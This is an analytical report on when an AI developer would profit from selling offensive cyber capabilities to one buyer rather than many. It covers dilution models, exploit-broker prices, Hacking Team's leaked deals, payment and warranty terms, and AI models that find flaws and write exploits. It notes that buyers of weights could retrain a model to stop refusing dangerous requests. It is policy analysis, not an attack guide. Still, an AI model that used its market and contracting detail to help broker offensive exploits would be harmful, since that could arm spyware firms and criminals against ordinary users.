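# Incentives for AI Developers to Sell Dangerous Capabilities Exclusively

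## What an AI developer could sell and what makes a sale exclusive

In computer security, an *offensive capability* is a means of breaking into or damaging computer systems, such as a tool, a service, or an AI model that makes such tools. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working attacks on them, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026). Spy agencies, police forces, spyware firms and criminals already pay for such attacks, so a developer with such a model has something to sell them. When would it earn more by selling an offensive capability to one buyer than to many?

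Suppose ten buyers want a capability, and one of them would pay $100 million to be its only holder. If each would pay $8 million when all ten get it, selling to everyone brings in $80 million, and the developer earns more from the exclusive sale. If each would still pay $15 million, selling to everyone brings in $150 million, and the exclusive sale earns less. Which sale earns more therefore depends on *dilution*, the fall in what a capability is worth to each buyer as more buyers get it, and much of the problem is working out how steep that fall is. A developer could still turn down the more profitable sale.

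### Flaws, exploits and the people who buy them

Some mistakes in software let an outsider take control. A *zero-day* is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. An *exploit* is working code, or a method, that uses a flaw to gain access to a system. Once the maker learns of the flaw, it can issue a *patch*, an update that removes it. The flaw then becomes an *n-day*, under the working definitions in the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process* (2025), a declaration from a conference on the trade in hacking tools. An attacker then has to look for machines whose owners have not updated, but there are usually many of them. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) points out that the patch also helps the attacker, because it reveals where the flaw was. An exploit therefore keeps some value after a patch, but mainly against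 targets that are slow to update.

Getting anything useful out of a modern system often takes a chain of several exploits, according to *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), which draws on interviews with about thirty people in and around the exploit trade. A single zero-day exploit against a widely used product may take six to eighteen months of full-time work.

Many states buy on the open market partly because they lack the staff to do this work themselves, according to the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts*. Spyware firms also buy exploits and build them into surveillance products for government customers. Google's threat analysts counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*). For the first time, they traced more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors than to traditional state espionage groups.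 They traced nine to financially motivated groups. These counts include only detected attacks, so they probably under-represent the most careful buyers.

Exploits often reach their users through an *exploit broker*, a firm that buys exploits from the people who find them and resells them, usually to governments. DeSombre Bernsen told the Atlantic Council that brokers become a problem when they connect sellers and buyers without any transparency to either. An exploit can pass through several brokers before it reaches an agency, and the person who wrote it may never learn how many governments received a copy.

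Defenders are also buyers. Many software companies run bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. A defender buys a report to fix the flaw, and the fix makes the exploit useless to everyone else who holds it.

### Five things a developer could sell

"Selling a capability" can mean quite different transactions, and they differ most in how much control the seller keeps afterwards.

| For sale | What the buyer can do | Can the seller watch or withdraw it? | Can the buyer pass it on? |
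|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a flaw | Fix the flaw, or write an exploit for it | No, short of telling the software's maker | Yes |
| Finished exploit | Break into systems that have the flaw | No, short of telling the software's maker | Yes |
| Hacking service | Name targets and receive the results | Yes | Only the results |
| Access to a model | Find flaws and make exploits on the developer's servers | Yes | Not the model, but whatever it produced |
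| Copy of the weights | Run and alter the model on its own machines | No | Yes, all of it |

A report is the least certain purchase of the five. Before Mythos, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search the Firefox browser for bugs and sent its maker, Mozilla, 112 reports. Carlini and colleagues say every report described a real bug. Mozilla accepted only 22 as security vulnerabilities and rated 14 of those as high severity, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026), a paper on the economics of finding and fixing flaws. A buyer who wants to attack something still has to find out which reports describe flaws that can be exploited, and then write the exploit.

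A finished exploit needs no further development, and the seller no longer controls it after the sale. The best record of such deals comes from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware firm whose emails leaked in 2015. In *Hacking Team*, Tsyrklevich went through the emails and found fairly ordinary purchasing, with test periods, warranties and payment in instalments. Two of the exploits that the firm had bought for Adobe's Flash player relied on flaws that stayed undiscovered until the leak, so the sellers' secrecy depended on the security of their customer's email.

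Exploits can also spread beyond their intended users. In *Coruna* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group tracked a kit of 23 iPhone exploits through 2025. The kit appeared first with a customer of a surveillance company, then with suspected Russian spies, and finally with a profit-seeking group operating from China. Google could not establish how it changed hands but suspects a second-hand market. The kit does not work on the latest version of the iPhone's software, but the last group still used it on a large scale.

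The only thing a seller can do after delivering an exploit is report the flaw to the software's maker, and once users update, the exploit stops working for everyone who has it. Hacking Team's technical chief claimed that VUPEN, an exploit firm it dealt with, deliberately made its own (presumably unsold) flaws useless after a set period to keep the market active.

The customer of a hacking service never holds the tool. Under the Pall Mall definitions, the customer usually picks the targets and receives the information, while the provider supplies the capability and often the infrastructure. The provider sees every job and can refuse the next one, but it also takes part in every break-in, which may expose it to legal liability. In a related arrangement, *access-as-a-service*, the customer gets a complete package that the vendor maintains, such as the Pegasus spyware of the Israeli firm NSO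 Group. DeSombre Bernsen found that this arrangement suits governments without skilled staff of their own. An AI developer could offer either one, with the model doing much of what the vendor's engineers do now. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes it as inevitable that somebody will deploy highly capable AI systems specifically for offensive operations.

A customer who buys access to a model sends requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can log the requests, block some of them and close the account. But it may do so too late to prevent harm. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* recounts that in 2025 Anthropic exposed a campaign in which Chinese state-backed hackers had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, and a handful of the intrusions had succeeded. A customer can also pass on any exploit that the model wrote, or use the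 model's answers to train another model, which is known as *distillation*. A spy agency may well pay less for a service that shows a private company its targets.

*Weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, and they can be copied as a file. A buyer with enough computing power can run the model where the developer can't monitor it, and can retrain it, including to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. The developer cannot take the weights back. The buyer can also sell services that use the model, so a developer that sells its weights to one customer may create a competitor.

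### Exclusive sale, restricted access and their neighbours

The seller keeps each of the five things above after selling it, and still knows the flaw, has the exploit or runs the model. An *exclusive sale* is therefore one in which the seller promises to supply nobody else, for a set time or permanently. The Hacking Team emails show buyers taking that promise on trust. If the same exploit later turns up elsewhere, the seller can blame *rediscovery*, which is someone else finding the same flaw independently, and the buyer has little evidence beyond the seller's word. DeSombre Bernsen concludes that governments can almost never be sure that they alone have a capability.

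*Restricted access* looks like an exclusive sale from outside, but the developer supplies a chosen group of approved users without promising any of them that it will refuse others. Anthropic's release of Mythos to roughly 50 organisations and OpenAI's parallel programme for defenders were both of this kind. Anthropic reportedly planned to add another 70 organisations, which it could hardly have done had it sold the first group exclusivity. The difference is whether the developer is still free to supply another suitable customer, a right it sells under an exclusive contract.

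The purpose usually differs too. *Asymmetry by Design*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, sets out *differential access*, a policy of giving defenders a capability earlier, or in a stronger form, than others. Its strictest version, "deny by default", limits the riskiest capabilities to selected defenders. A hospital that patches its systems loses nothing when another hospital does the same, so neither has much reason to pay for the other's exclusion. An intelligence agency that wants to keep using a flaw has a strong reason to pay to exclude others. The two arrangements can still feel much alike to those left out, because in both, one company decides who gets access. Fortune (2026) made that complaint about Mythos.

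*Early access* gives some customers access before others. It is a temporary exclusive sale only if the developer promises that just one customer will have access during that period. Exclusivity is also separate from secrecy, since a developer could sell secretly to twenty agencies or announce an exclusive contract in a press release.

A developer can also use the capability itself. If it keeps doing so after a sale, the customer is not the sole holder. Anthropic used Mythos to find thousands of serious flaws and began reporting them to the software's maintainers. If it had sold exclusive use of the model to an attacker, each report could have led maintainers to fix a flaw the customer was relying on. An exclusive contract with an attacker would therefore have to restrict the developer's defensive work as well as its sales.

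### Why a model is not a big exploit

Exploits have market prices, some in the millions of dollars, but AI capabilities for producing them mostly do not. Multiplying the number of exploits a model produces by a broker's price is a poor way to value the model. In one test on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Mythos produced working exploits 181 times, while Opus 4.6 had done so twice in several hundred attempts. But Mozilla had already patched all the flaws in the test, and the 181 successes may include several exploits of the same flaw. An exploit for one component must also be chained with others to get through a browser's other defences. Mythos did build such a chain in another case, from four flaws.

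Pesoli and colleagues give a more general reason for caution. They write the price of any security product as

P = f(U, S, X, R, A)

where U is its usefulness to the buyer, S its scarcity, X its exclusivity and operational constraints, R the legal and disclosure risk, and A the available substitutes. They leave the function f open, so the formula cannot produce a price. It does show why an old price may not carry over. A human team's exploit was scarce because it took months to make. A model that turns them out overnight changes S and A together, and the hundredth exploit on offer will not fetch what the first one did. The states behind the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) likewise expect AI to make intrusion tools more available.

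Exploits and models also lose their value differently. A single patch can make an exploit worthless, and sellers' contracts reflect that. When one of the flaws Hacking Team had paid for disappeared from Adobe's software within a month of the sale, the Russian freelancer who sold it, Vitaliy Toropov, supplied another exploit for free. A model is closer to a standing right to replacements, because after one flaw is patched it can look for the next. It loses value when other models can do the same. The closest existing arrangement is probably the catalogue subscription that DeSombre Bernsen describes, in which a buyer pays a flat fee for a year's access to everything a firm finds. Even that is a loose match, since Anthropic's model also writes and repairs ordinary software and was not trained specifically for attack.

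Exploit prices are still useful, more for calculating the *exclusivity premium* than for their level. This premium is the exclusive price of something divided by its non-exclusive price, and it indicates how much buyers value being the only buyer.

The assessment starts with dilution and uses the premium to quantify it. It then covers how many buyers the developer would serve, at what quality, and how much rivals might pay to prevent a sale. The developer's promise has to be believable, and the proceeds have to exceed what the sale costs the rest of its business. The assessment can then apply these steps to the restricted models of 2026, to a government as the only buyer, and to measures that would make an exclusive sale less attractive.

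## Estimating how far value falls when buyers share a capability

A capability loses value when buyers share it because each buyer's attacks may expose a flaw, competing buyers lose their edge over one another, and potential targets harden their systems. How much each cause matters depends on whether the developer sells a finished exploit or access to a model.

### Exposure, competition and hardening

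Every break-in leaves traces, and a defender who finds them can report the flaw and get it patched. In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) included this risk in a model of when to use an exploit. They call the chance that an exploit will still work next year its *persistence* if the holder doesn't use it now, and its *stealth* if the holder does. In their worked example, using the exploit halves its chance of survival, the payoff from using it in any year is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, and a payoff next year counts for 90% of the same payoff today. With persistence at 0.8, the exploit is worth 5.77 to a sole holder, whose best strategy is to use it only when the payoff is at least 3.

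The model has one holder, but a second is easy to add. Suppose a second buyer attacks every year, which again halves the flaw's chance of survival. The first buyer now faces a persistence of 0.4, and the value drops to 4.27, or 74% of what it was. Waiting is no longer worthwhile, so the first buyer attacks every year too. A third buyer lowers the value to 3.85, a further fall of only 10%. The value falls more slowly than the chance of survival because the gain from this year's attack doesn't depend on what happens to the flaw afterwards.

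A buyer who is saving an exploit for a crisis has more to lose, and the size of the loss depends on how readily the other buyer attacks. Axelrod and Iliev represent international politics with payoffs of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so that rare events matter most. With these payoffs and a flaw that lasts indefinitely if unused, the first buyer keeps about 45% of the value if the second attacks every year, and about 59% if the second acts only on payoffs of 8 or more.

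Recent cases fit this pattern. Google Threat Intelligence Group retrieved the complete Coruna kit only when the last of its three known users deployed it in broad campaigns. The group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes another iPhone exploit chain, which several surveillance vendors and suspected state hackers had used since at least November 2025. Google published its findings in March 2026. These cases can't prove the pattern, because the evidence would not include widely shared exploits that nobody caught.

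Competition between buyers can reduce a capability's value even if no defender notices anything. *Selling Information in Competitive Environments* (Bonatti, Dahleh and colleagues, 2022) models a seller whose customers are rivals. With two buyers, each gains 1 from acting on the right information and loses α when the other does so too. If α is 0, the buyers don't compete. If α is 1, the gain and loss cancel out when both are informed, and above 1 both would be better off if neither were informed. Two police forces investigating separate local crimes are probably near 0, while two states that each want an advantage over the other could be near 1 or above it.

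Hardening starts when potential targets learn what an attacker can do. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of China, which cut off exports of rare-earth minerals during a 2010 dispute with Japan. The importing countries then invested in other sources, so the same threat would not work as well again. In software, Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs, Canonical Changes to a Two-Week Stable* (2026) reports that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, moved to a two-week update cycle. Anthropic began a coordinated effort to strengthen defences because of what Mythos could do.

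Targets can start this kind of hardening after an announcement, before any sale. That hardening lowers the value to a sole buyer too, so an analyst should not count it as dilution. An extra buyer adds to the dilution only if its purchase or attacks prompt targets to harden more than they otherwise would.

### How the causes differ between an exploit and a model

All the buyers of a finished zero-day exploit depend on the same flaw, so one careless buyer can reveal it and ruin the exploit for the others. Exposure is usually the main concern, but competition also matters if the buyers are rivals. Hardening matters less at first, because faster updates don't fix a flaw that nobody has reported. An n-day exploit is different because the software's maker already knows about the flaw, so a second buyer can't reveal it.

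A model can find new flaws to replace patched ones, so exposure depends on how often separate customers find the same flaws. The evidence on that is mixed. The Linux kernel's security team has found that when a bug is discovered with AI, several researchers tend to find it at once, often on the same day (Pogorelec, 2026, *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*). Because secrecy would then protect nobody, the team handles the fixes publicly. When OpenAI's cyber model found and patched nearly 1,000 security issues in the kernel, people were already publicly discussing a third of them (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*).

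Controlled tests find less overlap. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) had ten inexpensive models look for 95 flaws that an AI system had found earlier. When the models first prepared a briefing on the code, all ten found 21 of the flaws and all missed another 11. Results also varied by chance. Each model made four identical passes, and in 62% of the cases where it found a flaw, it missed that flaw on at least one pass. Two customers of the same model could therefore find different flaws. The overlap would probably be smaller in a real search, because Simecek and colleagues told the models which files to examine.

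Different models seem less likely to find the same flaws when those flaws are harder to find. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether three other models could find six bugs linked to Mythos, with three attempts at each bug. GPT-5.5 found the target in 5 of its 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in one and Kimi K2 in none. There also seem to be plenty of flaws to find. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), the best of seven models found 116 unique bugs and the runner-up found 56 on the same budget, though not every bug is useful to an attacker.

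The flaws reported to the kernel team probably include many of the easier finds, while attackers pay most for flaws that others miss. Exposure is therefore likely to reduce the value of model access less than it reduces the value of a shared exploit. Hardening may reduce the value of model access more, because a general clean-up removes many of the flaws the model would have found.

### When sharing does no harm

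Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Data Markets* that other people holding the same data can help users who cooperate and hurt users who compete. Defenders mostly cooperate, even if they don't intend to. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes models that find flaws in browsers and operating systems and write the patches. Once the makers release those patches, everyone who runs the software benefits.

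This can reverse dilution, because each defender's systems become safer as more defenders use the model. But defenders won't necessarily pay more for access. A hospital, for example, gets the browser patch whether or not it bought access, so it may prefer to let somebody else pay.

Adding a defender to a group of attackers has the opposite effect, because the defender's patches remove flaws that the attackers use. An analyst should therefore estimate dilution separately for groups of attackers, groups of defenders and mixed groups.

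### From dilution to revenue

Let V be what a sole buyer would pay for a year of the capability. Suppose that each further buyer multiplies its value to everyone by d. If d is 0.6, for example, a second buyer reduces the value to 60% of V and a third reduces it to 36%. With n buyers, the developer brings in

revenue = n × V × d^(n−1)

Adding a second buyer multiplies revenue by 2d, so it raises revenue only if d is above one half. Going from n buyers to n + 1 multiplies revenue by d × (n + 1)/n. The fraction shrinks from 2 to 1.5 to 1.33 as buyers join, so if the second buyer lowers revenue, every later one lowers it further. One buyer therefore brings in more revenue than any larger number exactly when d is below one half, and at one half, one buyer and two bring in the same amount.

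As an illustration with invented numbers, take a developer with up to three possible buyers and a V of $100 million a year.

| Value of d | Revenue from one buyer | Revenue from two buyers | Revenue from three buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $100m | $80m | $48m |
| 0.6 | $100m | $120m | $108m |
| 0.9 | $100m | $180m | $243m |

If d is 0.4, two buyers would pay only $40 million each, so the developer earns most from an exclusive sale. If d is 0.6, it earns most by selling to two buyers, because a third raises revenue only if d is above two thirds. If d is 0.9, it earns most by selling to all three.

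Comparing only a sale to one buyer with a sale to everyone can miss the number of buyers that brings in the most revenue. In the earlier example, one buyer would pay $100 million or ten would pay $8 million each, which implies a d of about 0.76. At that d, four buyers would bring in about $172 million, compared with $100 million from one buyer and $80 million from ten.

### Where the formula goes wrong

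Real buyers differ. Suppose, in the same illustration, that the second buyer would pay only $50 million as the sole holder. Selling to both then brings in d × $150 million, which exceeds $100 million only if d is above two thirds. The threshold is higher if the second buyer would pay even less, or if its attacks are unusually likely to expose the flaw.

Serving each customer may also cost the developer money. If it costs $20 million a year, a second buyer raises profit only if d is above 0.6. Copying an exploit costs almost nothing. Model access uses computing power, but a search can be cheap. Simecek and colleagues spent $128 on four passes over all 95 flaws with their best model. Support, monitoring and legal checks could easily cost more than the computing.

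The threshold of one half also assumes that buyers pay the full value of what they get. It stays the same if the developer captures an equal share of that value from every buyer, because the share cancels out. But a sole buyer might bargain harder, which would make the exclusive sale less attractive.

Competition can also make a capability less valuable to buyers without lowering the price they would pay. In the model by Bonatti and colleagues, a buyer who declines still suffers when its rival buys. Suppose two competitors have no chance of guessing the information, and each loses α if the other has it. A buyer ends up with 1 − α if both have it and −α if only its rival does. The difference is 1 whatever the size of α, so each would pay the same as if it had no competitor, provided it believes the seller will supply the rival anyway. The same fear raises what a buyer would pay to keep the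 rival out, so ignoring it could bias the comparison between exclusive and shared sales in either direction.

The 'd' in the formula also doesn't have to stay constant. *Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality* (Hossain and Chen, 2023) subtracts a separate loss for each rival's purchase instead of multiplying. If each rival's purchase takes $40 million off the $100 million the capability is worth to a sole buyer, two buyers bring in $120 million, the same as when d is 0.6. Three buyers bring in only $60 million, compared with $108 million if d stays at 0.6.

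The extended exploit example has the opposite pattern, with a large first loss and a smaller second one. If a second buyer cuts the value per buyer to 45% of the original and a third cuts what is left by a tenth, revenue falls from $100 million to $90 million, then rises to about $122 million. Selling to one buyer earns more than selling to two but less than selling to three, so the one-half test gives the wrong answer.

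### Putting a number on d

An analyst should first decide what the developer is selling, for how long and to which kind of buyer. The period matters a great deal. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) studied 207 exploits that a private research group held between 2002 and 2016. Outsiders found and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws they used within 90 days, 5.7% within a year and 40% over the 14 years.

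Ablon's 5.7% figure measures how often flaws became public with no extra buyer involved. This is closer to persistence than to d, so subtracting it from one would not give d. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* adds that the dataset was small and possibly atypical.

Estimates of how long an exploit lasts also differ widely. Ablon's average was 6.9 years, while Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, put it closer to one year in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. These averages correspond to yearly persistence of very roughly 0.9 and 0.4. In the exploit example with payoffs from 1 to 6, if a second buyer attacks every year, d is about 0.67 for the longer-lived exploit and 0.90 for the shorter-lived one. The shorter-lived exploit has the higher d because the second buyer has less future value to destroy.

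For model access, the developer could run a trial in which several teams work separately with the same model, budget and list of targets. The developer would then count how many of the flaws useful to an attacker were found by more than one team. Having one team repeat the search would show how much of the difference between teams' findings was luck. The trial would measure overlap, but the analyst would still have to estimate how often one customer's attacks lead to a shared flaw being patched, and how much the customers compete.

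Discoveries by outsiders need separate treatment because they can lower V even for a sole buyer. If researchers with other models find the same flaws on the same day, refusing a second customer does little to protect the first, so d may be close to 1. Exclusivity is worth most when the developer's model is well ahead of the models everyone else can use.

The analyst can check the result against price ratios in past exploit sales and against what buyers say they would pay if others also held the capability and if no one else did. Buyers have reason to distort their answers, and a single figure would imply more precision than the evidence supports. In the illustration, if the evidence only narrows d to between 0.4 and 0.6, an exclusive sale could bring in $20 million a year more than selling to two buyers, or $20 million less.

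## Reading the price of exclusivity from exploit sales

To work out an exclusivity premium, an analyst needs an exclusive and a non-exclusive price for the same exploit. Few such pairs are public, and the best ones come from Hacking Team's leaked emails.

### Two sellers with very different premiums

After a break-in at Hacking Team exposed its emails, Tsyrklevich used them to reconstruct the firm's dealings with exploit sellers since 2009. The people writing the emails were bargaining and didn't expect anyone else to read them, so the prices are more trustworthy than those a seller gives a journalist. But the emails show the market only as one rather weak buyer saw it. Many exploit firms sold only to governments and refused to work with Hacking Team, and the established firms that did approach it mostly offered old or overpriced exploits.

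Vitaliy Toropov, the Russian freelancer, sold the firm three Adobe Flash Player exploits non-exclusively between October 2013 and April 2015, for $45,000, $40,000 and $39,000. He charged about three times as much for an exclusive sale. Tsyrklevich infers that Toropov probably resold the non-exclusive exploits often. One entry in the catalogue of Netragard, an exploit broker, closely matches Toropov's description of a Flash exploit.

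Another broker, Vulnerabilities Brokerage International (VBI), quoted Hacking Team $105,000 for exclusive use of a Firefox exploit and $84,000 for non-exclusive use, so exclusivity cost only 1.25 times as much. Hacking Team wanted the exploit mainly for attacks on Tor Browser, a privacy browser that shares Firefox's code, but the talks dragged on and VBI sold it to another buyer.

Both exclusive prices are quotes, and Tsyrklevich found no sign that Hacking Team paid either. VBI cut its asking price for exclusive rights to a Windows exploit from $150,000 to $95,000, and Hacking Team apparently still didn't buy. A premium calculated from opening prices will be wrong if sellers discount the exclusive version more or less than the non-exclusive one.

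### When selling to several buyers earns more

Call the non-exclusive price p, the premium m and the expected number of non-exclusive buyers N. An exclusive sale brings in m × p, and non-exclusive sales bring in N × p. Selling to several buyers therefore earns more when

N × p > m × p, which simplifies to N > m

The price itself drops out, so the seller only has to compare the expected number of buyers with the premium.

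At Toropov's premium, three non-exclusive buyers bring in as much as one exclusive buyer, and a fourth makes non-exclusive selling the better choice. At VBI's premium, the break-even point is 1.25 buyers, so two are enough. Together they would have paid $168,000, compared with $105,000 from a sole buyer. If VBI had been sure of one buyer and had put the chance of a second at 40%, it would have expected 1.4 buyers and earned about $118,000 on average without exclusivity.

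In the illustration with invented numbers, one buyer would pay $100 million to be the sole holder. If ten buyers would pay $8 million each, the premium is 12.5, which is more than ten, so the exclusive sale earns more. If they would pay $15 million each, the premium is about 6.7 and selling to all ten earns more. The premium changes with the number of buyers, so a developer can't use the premium from a sale to two buyers to assess a sale to ten.

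It is hard to estimate d, the factor by which each additional buyer multiplies an exploit's value to every buyer, from the premium for exclusivity, because sellers rarely tell a buyer how many others will get the exploit. If n buyers share a capability and each pays what it is worth to them, the premium is 1/d^(n−1), so the same premium can imply quite different values of d depending on n.

| Buyers who share the exploit | d if the premium is 1.25 | d if the premium is 3 |
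|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

Toropov's premium could reflect steep dilution between two buyers or fairly mild dilution among five. d is below the one-half threshold only in the two-buyer case.

### Why the two premiums differ

The premium may mostly reflect how many copies the seller expected to sell. A seller who expects three sales will want about three times the price to sell to only one buyer. If so, Toropov expected about three buyers, while VBI expected one and saw a small chance of a second. Toropov's first sales were Flash exploits that worked on both Windows and Macs, which would have widened the market. Tsyrklevich cautions that it is hard to tell how well Flash and Firefox exploits resold.

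If that explanation is right, the quoted prices are weak evidence about dilution. Even if a buyer lost very little when others had the exploit, the seller would still ask for three times the price to make up for the lost sales.

Buyers may also pay little extra for exclusivity if they doubt the seller's promise not to resell. Charlie Miller, a researcher who had worked for the US National Security Agency, described in *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (2007) how personal contacts helped assure a buyer that there would be no resale.

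The price of exclusivity probably also depends on the kind of buyer. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) describes how spyware vendors spread the cost of one exploit chain over many government customers. An exclusive purchase would keep the exploit from a vendor's competitors, but the vendor's own customers would still share it. Hacking Team's emails can't show what an intelligence agency would have paid for an exploit it was saving for a few targets, because the sellers who supplied such agencies mostly avoided Hacking Team.

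The gap between the two premiums is large enough to change a developer's decision. In the illustration, three buyers want the capability, and a sole holder would pay $100 million a year. With a premium of 3, each buyer would pay about $33 million, so selling to all three would earn the same as selling exclusively. With a premium of 1.25, each would pay $80 million, for a total of $240 million. An analyst could reasonably test both figures, but two old quotes are not enough to choose between them.

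### Who loses when a patch arrives

Two exploits sold at the same price can be very different deals, because the contract decides who bears the loss if a patch makes the exploit worthless soon after delivery. In early 2007, Miller was helping an acquaintance sell a flaw in Microsoft's PowerPoint. They had agreed on a price of $12,000 with a security company when Miller learned that Microsoft had already patched the flaw, less than four weeks after the acquaintance found it. The sale had not been completed, so the acquaintance bore the whole loss.

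Staged payments divide the loss from a patch between buyer and seller. Hacking Team agreed to pay for Toropov's first exploit in monthly instalments of $20,000, $15,000 and $10,000, and could stop if Adobe patched the flaw. A patch after the first payment would have cost the buyer $20,000 and the seller the remaining $25,000. VBI's terms for the Windows exploit were half up front and the rest in four instalments over four months, after two weeks of testing. Netragard's contract with Hacking Team's American representative split any price above $40,000 into payments of 50%, 25% and 25%.

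A seller can work out what such a schedule is worth. Suppose, as an illustration, that a flaw has a 10% chance of being patched each month and the buyer pays 50% on delivery and 25% after each of the next two months. The seller can expect

50% + (0.9 × 25%) + (0.9² × 25%) ≈ 93% of the price

If the monthly chance is 30%, the seller's expected share of the price falls to about 80%. To earn the same income, the seller must raise the price or ask for more of it on delivery.

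A replacement warranty divides the risk differently, because the seller keeps the money and gives the buyer another exploit if the first is patched. Before the third sale, Toropov offered to replace the exploit if a patch arrived within two months, but wanted full payment up front in return. Hacking Team was wary and kept paying in instalments, though it still got a free replacement for that exploit. A buyer in the middle of an operation may well prefer a replacement to a refund.

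A replacement exploit has to differ enough from the original to keep working after the original's flaw is patched. Toropov's first two exploits relied on such similar flaws that Hacking Team feared Adobe would find both at once. Toropov replied that Adobe's security team never found similar bugs. Adobe fixed the first flaw in April 2015 but missed the second.

These terms affect the choice between exclusive and non-exclusive sales. A seller can give the same replacement to every non-exclusive customer, but an exclusive customer needs an exploit that nobody else has. Patches also reduce the number of buyers a seller can expect, because a flaw may be patched before later buyers arrive. With the same invented 10% monthly risk, a flaw has a 53% chance of surviving six months and a 28% chance of surviving a year. One buyer now, one in six months and one in a year therefore count as about 1.8 buyers.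 Selling to them non-exclusively would be expected to earn more than an exclusive sale at 1.25 times the non-exclusive price, but much less than one at 3 times that price.

The risk that a patch will disable an exploit may be rising. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in its October 2026 update, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). September's record of nearly 1,000 was about ten times the usual monthly number. Attackers were known to be using only one of the October flaws, so the total doesn't show how many working exploits the update disabled. But a seller who offers a two-month warranty on a Windows exploit now takes on more risk than Toropov did with Flash.

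A developer that sells monthly access to a model is in effect paid in stages, since a dissatisfied customer can stop paying. The model can also supply replacement exploits.

### How far to trust a price

*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation produced with AI research agents, ranks price evidence by how likely it is that money changed hands:

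1. Sales confirmed in court
2. Leaked invoices and contracts
3. Government statements
4. Reporting with named sources
5. Reporting with anonymous sources
6. Brokers' advertised offers
7. Forum listings
8. Industry estimates

The gap between top prices and those in the lower half can be large. Eight exploits stolen from the US contractor L3Harris brought in about $1.3 million in total, according to court records. The broker that bought them, Operation Zero, had advertised up to $20 million for a single chain of phone exploits. The comparison is rough because the eight exploits may not have been phone chains.

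The ranking is sensible, but the compilation contains mistakes that matter for estimating a premium, including two exclusive prices without good evidence. It lists VBI's $95,000 Windows deal as an exclusive sale, although Tsyrklevich found signs that it never went through. It also labels an Adobe Reader exploit that Hacking Team bought for $80,500 as exclusive, although Netragard's catalogue had offered it non-exclusively.

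A highly ranked price may still be useless for measuring the exclusivity premium. Measuring the premium requires an exclusive and a non-exclusive price for the same exploit, from the same seller, at about the same time, but court records and invoices usually give only one price per deal. A leaked email that quotes both prices can therefore be more useful here than a court-confirmed sale.

Miller's account is fairly strong evidence of what one buyer paid, because it is the seller's own record of the deal. In 2006 one US agency offered $10,000 for an exploit against a common Linux program. A second agreed to pay $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux. Two weeks later the second agency was still testing, and Miller accepted $50,000 from it without the condition. That was five times the first agency's offer, a larger gap than either premium in the Hacking Team emails.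 Finding the right buyer may therefore matter more to a seller than choosing between exclusive and non-exclusive terms.

Brokers' price lists are easier to find but harder to use. Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, advertises $5–7 million for iPhone exploits, up to $5 million for Android, up to $3.5 million for the Safari browser and up to $3 million for Chrome, according to SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program*. These are the most it says it will pay. Pesoli and colleagues describe them as prices for exclusive, working capability, but exclusive here means that the finder sells only to the broker. If the broker then resells the exploit to several governments, its offer reflects what all of them would pay, and a sole end user might pay more or less.

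Intermediaries also take a cut, so the price quoted to the finder can't be directly compared with the price quoted to the final buyer. Ellis reports that Maor Shwartz, a former broker, charged a commission of 17% on sales to companies and 15% on sales to governments. Payment for larger deals was spread over three to six months.

The public lists have become less informative. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter*, which surveyed price lists available in early 2026, still relied on Crowdfense's 2024 programme. SecurityWeek reported that Zerodium, an American broker that had long advertised its prices, appears to have closed in early 2025, and that the United States sanctioned Operation Zero in February 2026. Krebs on Security (2026) found that IRIS C2, a newer firm that advertises million-dollar payouts, is run by two convicted felons whose previous ventures included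 fake intelligence companies. Advertising an offer costs a firm nothing, and some firms may do it mainly to attract attention.

Forum listings sometimes quote both exclusive and non-exclusive prices. The compilation includes a 2024 listing for an exploit against Fortinet's network software at about $60,000 exclusive and $30,000 non-exclusive, a premium of 2. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026) records a listing for a complete iPhone attack at $17,000 exclusive or between $900 and $3,000 non-exclusive, a premium of about 6 to 19. But Crowdfense advertises roughly 300 times that exclusive price for iPhone exploits. A seller who had such an attack would be very unlikely to offer it for $17,000, so the listing is probably fraudulent and its premium meaningless.

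### What cheap AI discovery does to prices

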